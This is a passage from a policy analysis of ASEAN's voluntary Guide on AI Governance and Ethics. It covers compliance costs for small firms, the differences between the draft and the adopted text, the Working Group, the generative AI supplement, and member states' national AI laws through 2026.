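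At the regional level, ASEAN makes three proposals. The first is a Working Group on AI Governance, with representatives from each member state, to implement the recommendations and suggest updates. The second is to adapt the Guide to generative AI, which ASEAN (2025) later did in a supplement. The Guide itself suggests some measures, such as digital watermarks on AI-generated content and a framework dividing responsibility between the parties involved. The third is a collection of case studies from organisations that follow the Guide. ASEAN hopes the publicity will reward them and encourage others to copy them, starting "a virtuous cycle of trust in AI". This could work for companies that customers already know and watch, but publicity puts little pressure on companies whose use of AI goes unnoticed.

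### Cost, staff and legal remedies

Fong supports the Guide's light-touch approach in the 2024 paper on putting it into practice. She values the Guide as a common starting point for countries at very different stages and approves of its emphasis on human control. Her objections concern what companies and governments would need in order to use it.

The first is cost. Small companies pay more per employee and may have to hire consultants, while large ones can use their own experts. Fong worries that this will widen the gap between them. Many businesses could be affected, since about 97% of those in ASEAN are micro, small or medium-sized, according to the Lowy Institute's *Which way ASEAN's AI governance approach*.

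ASEAN concedes that a central governing body "may be too onerous for smaller companies" and suggests that they concentrate on managing the risks such a body would address. But the questionnaire has no short version, although companies may skip any of its 39 questions that are not relevant to them. In August 2026, the Tech for Good Institute's *Building the AI Capabilities Southeast Asia’s SMEs Need to Stay Competitive* still called for simpler templates and a sandbox that small firms could use more easily.

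Nguyen, in *Navigating AI Governance and Ethics Across ASEAN*, counts the Guide's value to small businesses among its main strengths, because they often lack technical and legal teams. A free questionnaire saves them from paying a consultant to write one, but a five-person company may have nobody who can say whether its training data is representative. Fong addresses this problem more directly, proposing that governments could offer small firms temporary tax breaks or matching grants for training, and that companies could introduce the safeguards in stages, starting with the most harmful uses.

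Money will not help much if there are too few specialists to hire. Fong cites a 2024 survey by the professional association ISACA in which 41% of open privacy jobs took more than three months to fill. Another survey estimated a worldwide shortage of four million cybersecurity professionals, 2.7 million of them in the Asia-Pacific region. These figures cover a much larger area than Southeast Asia and do not count AI governance jobs separately, so they show that people with related skills are hard to hire, but not how many people the Guide would require.

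Fong's last main objection is that the Guide concentrates on preventing harm and offers little to people AI has already harmed. She wants governments to consider laws that give victims legal recourse, perhaps starting by adding AI-generated content to existing copyright law, which would be quicker than drafting a new act. She recognises this would be hard in some countries. Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam all ranked in the bottom half of the world for the rule of law in the World Bank figures she uses, so a new right to sue might do little for victims there.

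ASEAN could still have recommended that its members create one. In the invented example, the 1,000 people wrongly refused a loan could complain to the lender if it had a complaints channel. If the lender ignored them, they would have to rely on whatever their national law already offered.

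## What changed between the draft and the adopted Guide, and since

ASEAN's digital ministers endorsed the Guide at their fourth meeting, in Singapore on 1 and 2 February 2024. In ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2024), they call it "a practical and implementable tool" that will support trusted uses of AI in the region. At the previous year's meeting in Boracay, the ministers had said that emerging technologies needed policies and regulations. The 2024 statement repeats that sentence, changing only the pairing to "policies and guidance". The change may be only editorial, but "guidance" suits a voluntary text better.

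The ministers also adopted ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024), which lists the Guide first among nine regional texts and projects meant to build trust in the digital economy. Both documents are marked "as of 31 January 2023", surely a mistake for 2024. Officials had therefore settled the wording by the day before the ministers met, much as Reuters' sources had predicted in October.

### What survived from the draft

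This comparison relies only on Reuters' paraphrase of the draft, so it can show whether ASEAN kept a feature that the reporters mentioned, but not whether it added one.

| Reported by Reuters in October 2023 | Adopted Guide, February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Voluntary, and meant to guide domestic regulation | Voluntary; authorities should refer to it when they write policy |
| No category of unacceptable risk | Three grades of risk, none of them forbidden |
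| Companies assess risks and train staff, but choose the specifics | The same, with a questionnaire as an example |
| Companies consider cultural differences | Companies consider local norms and values when they assess risks |
| Governments help to fund research and development | Governments offer grants, scholarships and computing infrastructure |
| Periodic review | A "living document" for periodic review, in consultation with industry |
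| Sets up a working group | Recommends a working group |
| Warns of misinformation, deepfakes and impersonation, and leaves the response to each country | Warns of the same risks, and asks ASEAN to write regional guidelines |

Most of the draft's reported features survived, and only the working group and the response to deepfakes look different. The advice on culture is still ambiguous. ASEAN warns companies that some products or topics may be acceptable in some countries but not in others, which is close to asking them to respect local limits on speech. It also wants developers to use enough training data in the relevant languages, which is about quality rather than speech.

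### The Working Group on AI Governance

Reuters wrote that the draft "sets up" a working group under the digital ministers. The adopted Guide only recommends one, and uses "can" to describe its members and tasks. The reporters probably shortened a recommendation, though a government may have asked for softer language, perhaps because it thought that ministers, rather than a guidebook, should create new bodies. ASEAN's own documents vary just as much. In the joint statement, the ministers welcomed "the recommendation" to set up the group, while in the declaration from the same meeting they agreed to work together through its "establishment".

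The group exists now, so the difference no longer matters in practice. According to IMDA, which chairs it, senior officials established it in Phnom Penh in March 2024, a month after the endorsement. In January 2025 the ministers widened its mandate to cover all of ASEAN's work on AI, including safety, standards and regulation.

The group has published little. IMDA's web page, last updated in September 2025, lists two guides as the group's projects. ASEAN endorsed one before the group existed, and the other is the 2025 supplement on generative AI. The page does not mention the collection of case studies ASEAN proposed in 2024. In ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), from the ministers' meeting in Hanoi that January, the ministers "noted the progress" of the group and mentioned training and dialogue with companies, but no new guidance from the group.

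Companies are visibly involved in this work. The group met in June 2025 alongside a Microsoft seminar on the AI economy, and in September alongside a course for policy leaders held with Google and a Singaporean school of public policy. IMDA's page gives the ASEAN Foundation, which ASEAN created, and UNESCO, a UN agency, as its two examples of "academia and civil society". Independent groups may also take part, but the page does not list any.

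In October 2025 ASEAN's heads of government adopted a declaration establishing the ASEAN AI Safety Network. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) assigns the Working Group to lead "policy harmonisation" and collective safety efforts, with the network in support. In January 2026 the ministers were still discussing how to put the network into operation.

### Deepfakes and generative AI

The change most likely to be real concerns who should respond to generative AI. According to Reuters, the draft left this to individual countries. In the adopted Guide, ASEAN calls it "imperative" to develop regional guidelines for generative AI and suggests this as a good first project for the Working Group. ASEAN may therefore have moved from national responses towards a common one between October and February.

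The two accounts are compatible, though. A draft could have recommended regional guidelines and still let each government decide what to do about deepfakes. The adopted text also leaves that decision to governments. The drafters had material on the subject early enough, since their section on generative AI refers to a 2023 discussion paper by IMDA and the company Aicadium on building trust in such systems.

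ASEAN produced the guidelines within a year, launching the *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI* at the next Digital Ministers' Meeting on 17 January 2025. Juwita (2025) reported in The Jakarta Post that member states may adopt the expanded guide's recommendations voluntarily.

Unlike the Guide itself, ASEAN wrote the supplement mainly for policymakers. It takes over the six risks listed in 2024 and recommends action in nine areas:

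- accountability
- data
- trusted development and deployment
- incident reporting
- testing and assurance
- security
- content provenance (ways of showing where a text, image or recording came from)
- research on safety and alignment
- AI for the public good

Incident reporting is an important addition because it could give some evidence of harm to governments that prefer to wait before regulating. Content provenance is also notable because EU officials had urged Asian governments in 2023 to adopt rules that included disclosure of AI-generated content. ASEAN addressed the subject but did not require disclosure.

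The supplement otherwise keeps the Guide's approach. ASEAN asks for a "pro-innovation" regional response and cites an estimate that generative AI could be worth nearly S$6 trillion to the wider Asia-Pacific region through 2038. It wants companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI and how their data is used, but, as in the 2024 Guide, lets them weigh disclosure against protecting commercial secrets.

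ASEAN leaves the dangers of the most advanced models for "future consideration", on the grounds that they are not yet widespread in the region. This is a weak reason for delay. People in Southeast Asia can use a model over the internet wherever its developer is based, and a criminal abroad can use one against them.

### When the drafters wrote the text

Two of the Guide's footnotes contain evidence of its age. Both cite the same OECD paper on privacy-enhancing technologies through temporary download links, which encode expiry times of 12:07 and 13:06 UTC on 3 September 2023. Somebody must have generated the links before then, more than five weeks before Reuters published its story.

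Other footnotes fit this date. The latest dated source in the chapters on principles and company practice is a web page from July 2023, so the drafters seem to have done much of their research before companies commented on the October draft. They could still have reworded any sentence afterwards without adding a footnote.

The name of ASEAN's published file includes the digits 201223, which probably stand for 20 December 2023. If so, a nearly finished version existed about six weeks before the endorsement and ten weeks after the Reuters story. That gave ASEAN enough time to collect comments and act on them. Companies could therefore have changed the text in the autumn, but the dates do not show that they did.

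### Whether companies changed the draft

The adopted Guide contains a lot of corporate material. ASEAN uses a diagram from the *AI Ethics Playbook* of the GSMA, the trade association of mobile network operators, to show how a company might refer ethical problems to more senior staff. It recommends model cards, short documents that describe what a model is for and how well it performs, and gives examples from Google and Salesforce. Its list of tools for explaining AI decisions includes Salesforce's OmniXAI and IBM's AIX360. In a case study, the consultancy EY describes itself as "a leader in Artificial Intelligence".

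The final text mentions products from Google and IBM, which had both received the draft, but their comments may not be the reason. The playbook, the model cards and the tools were all public, and anyone writing practical advice on AI in 2023 could have found them. Salesforce is mentioned as often as Google, although Reuters did not name it as a recipient. Meta did receive the draft but has no comparable place in the advice.

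The drafters probably took the Guide's exception for commercially important algorithms from Singapore's Model Framework, as they did the four headings and the risk grid. In 2020, the Model Framework accepted that companies might have good reason not to explain an algorithm, and its examples included proprietary information and fraud prevention.

IBM's praise for the draft's similarity to the NIST framework also suggests that the framework influenced the Guide early. The adopted Guide recommends NIST's playbook on managing AI risks and relies on another NIST publication for its definitions of bias. Since IBM noticed the similarity in October, at least some of it was already in the draft that companies received. Companies could have suggested the NIST material before then, since IMDA does not say when the consultations with industry took place.

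Companies influenced the Guide in that its drafters borrowed from them, but none of this proves that the companies' comments changed the draft.

### Banned uses and national laws

ASEAN never added a list of forbidden uses. The closest provision in the adopted Guide is a general statement that nobody should use AI for malicious purposes or to deceive people into decisions that harm them. The Guide names manipulative design as something to avoid, but not social scoring or any kind of surveillance.

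The contrast with the EU grew sharper after the endorsement. The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, a year after the ministers met in Singapore. Its duties for high-risk uses were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, by up to 16 months for the uses listed in the Act. This could encourage Southeast Asian officials who thought the EU had moved too fast, though the proposal would keep the rules binding.

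Some ASEAN members have meanwhile turned to legislation. Vietnam's National Assembly passed a Law on Artificial Intelligence on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law sorts AI systems into high, medium and low risk and prohibits certain conduct, such as using AI to exploit the weaknesses of vulnerable people. The Guide has similar risk grades, but such grades are so common in AI policy that the similarity is weak evidence that Vietnam borrowed from the Guide.

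Vietnam hosted the Digital Ministers' Meeting after the vote on the law but before the law took effect. Its prime minister, Pham Minh Chinh, called there for "effective implementation" of the Guide, according to CAND's *Vietnam pledges continued active, responsible role in ASEAN digital cooperation*. Vietnam evidently sees no conflict between the law and the Guide, and there is none, because the Guide does not replace national laws.

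Malaysia held a consultation on an AI Governance Bill in July 2026. The Philippines took a quicker route in November, when President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. signed Executive Order 131. The order adopts a national AI governance framework and creates a council of government agencies to coordinate it (Newsbytes.PH, *Marcos Jr. issues EO creating AI council to oversee PH policy, infra*, 2026). Such an order organises the government's own work, but does less than an act of Congress to create new rights for people whom an AI system has treated unfairly.

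Such rights already mattered in practice. In June 2026, Tupaz, Huesca and Bayongan pointed out in *Where does the Philippines stand on AI regulation?* that AI was making decisions about Filipinos in hiring, credit scoring, content moderation and public services. They wrote that ASEAN had guidelines, but that adoption and enforcement depended on each member state's discretion and capacity.

### The Philippine plan for a regional framework

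Before the ministers endorsed the Guide, Martin Romualdez had promised a regional legal framework for 2026, which was the most direct challenge to the voluntary approach. He wanted to base it on the Philippines' own draft legislation, according to Reuters' *Philippines to propose ASEAN AI regulatory framework, house speaker says* (2024). The Japan Times (2024) quotes him as calling it "a gift to the ASEAN".

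By the end of 2025 the plan looked doubtful. In RSIS's *Regional and Domestic Interests in the Philippines’ ASEAN Agenda* (2025), Jose Miguelito Enriquez gave two reasons. The talks on the Digital Economy Framework Agreement had shown that a binding text could take years, and some neighbours with more comprehensive national AI frameworks would be more credible advocates than the Philippines. Enriquez thought guidance for particular sectors, such as healthcare and finance, was more practical. By then, Philippine diplomats were talking more about ethics than law. Bernama's *Philippines To Promote Ethical AI Use As 2026 ASEAN Chair* (2025) quotes a foreign affairs official promising that the country would help ASEAN use AI safely, responsibly and equitably.

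Enriquez's second reason proved sound. News of the Philippines' executive order came on 16 November 2026, in the middle of the last ASEAN summit the country would chair that year, so it had hardly any time left to offer its framework to other members as a model. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) mentions no regional AI law, but the report is short and may have left out any discussion of one.

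His prediction about sectors has come partly true in finance. *ASEAN banks push common Artificial Intelligence governance framework* (Magsaysay, 2026) reports that Southeast Asian banking associations, meeting in Manila in November 2026, agreed to work on a common baseline for AI governance in banks. But the initiative came from the industry, not from ASEAN's governments.

### Whether the voluntary approach held

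ASEAN's guidance on AI was still voluntary in December 2026, despite calls for something stronger. *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* (2026), a January opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, argued for binding rules because the region's regulation was becoming fragmented. The ministers who met in Hanoi that month also wanted policies to converge, but they did not propose to achieve this by law. They noted recommendations from a dialogue with companies, written as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each country could select what suited it. That phrase describes a single project, but the approach may conflict with the "policy harmonisation" promised in the declaration adopted at the same meeting, since policies may not become much more alike if every government chooses different recommendations.

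The exception is the binding Digital Economy Framework Agreement. The ASEAN Secretariat expects it to enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026), although 180 days from the signing would be mid-May. It is a trade agreement and does not make the Guide's advice to companies mandatory.

Reuters described the draft as a guide for domestic regulation, so national legislation does not in itself mean the voluntary approach has failed. A fairer test is whether those laws are similar enough for a company to comply with them together. The region has too few AI laws in force to judge that yet, and one government's law may draw more on EU or Chinese rules than on the ASEAN Guide.

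Singapore, which led the drafting in 2023, chairs ASEAN in 2027. Its digital minister, Josephine Teo, plans to encourage small businesses to use AI and to make it easier to move data across borders, according to *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (Baharudin, 2026). Prime Minister Lawrence Wong has also called for further steps towards a single ASEAN market. As firms operate more across the region's borders, they will more often have to deal with differences between national AI laws, which a voluntary guide cannot remove.
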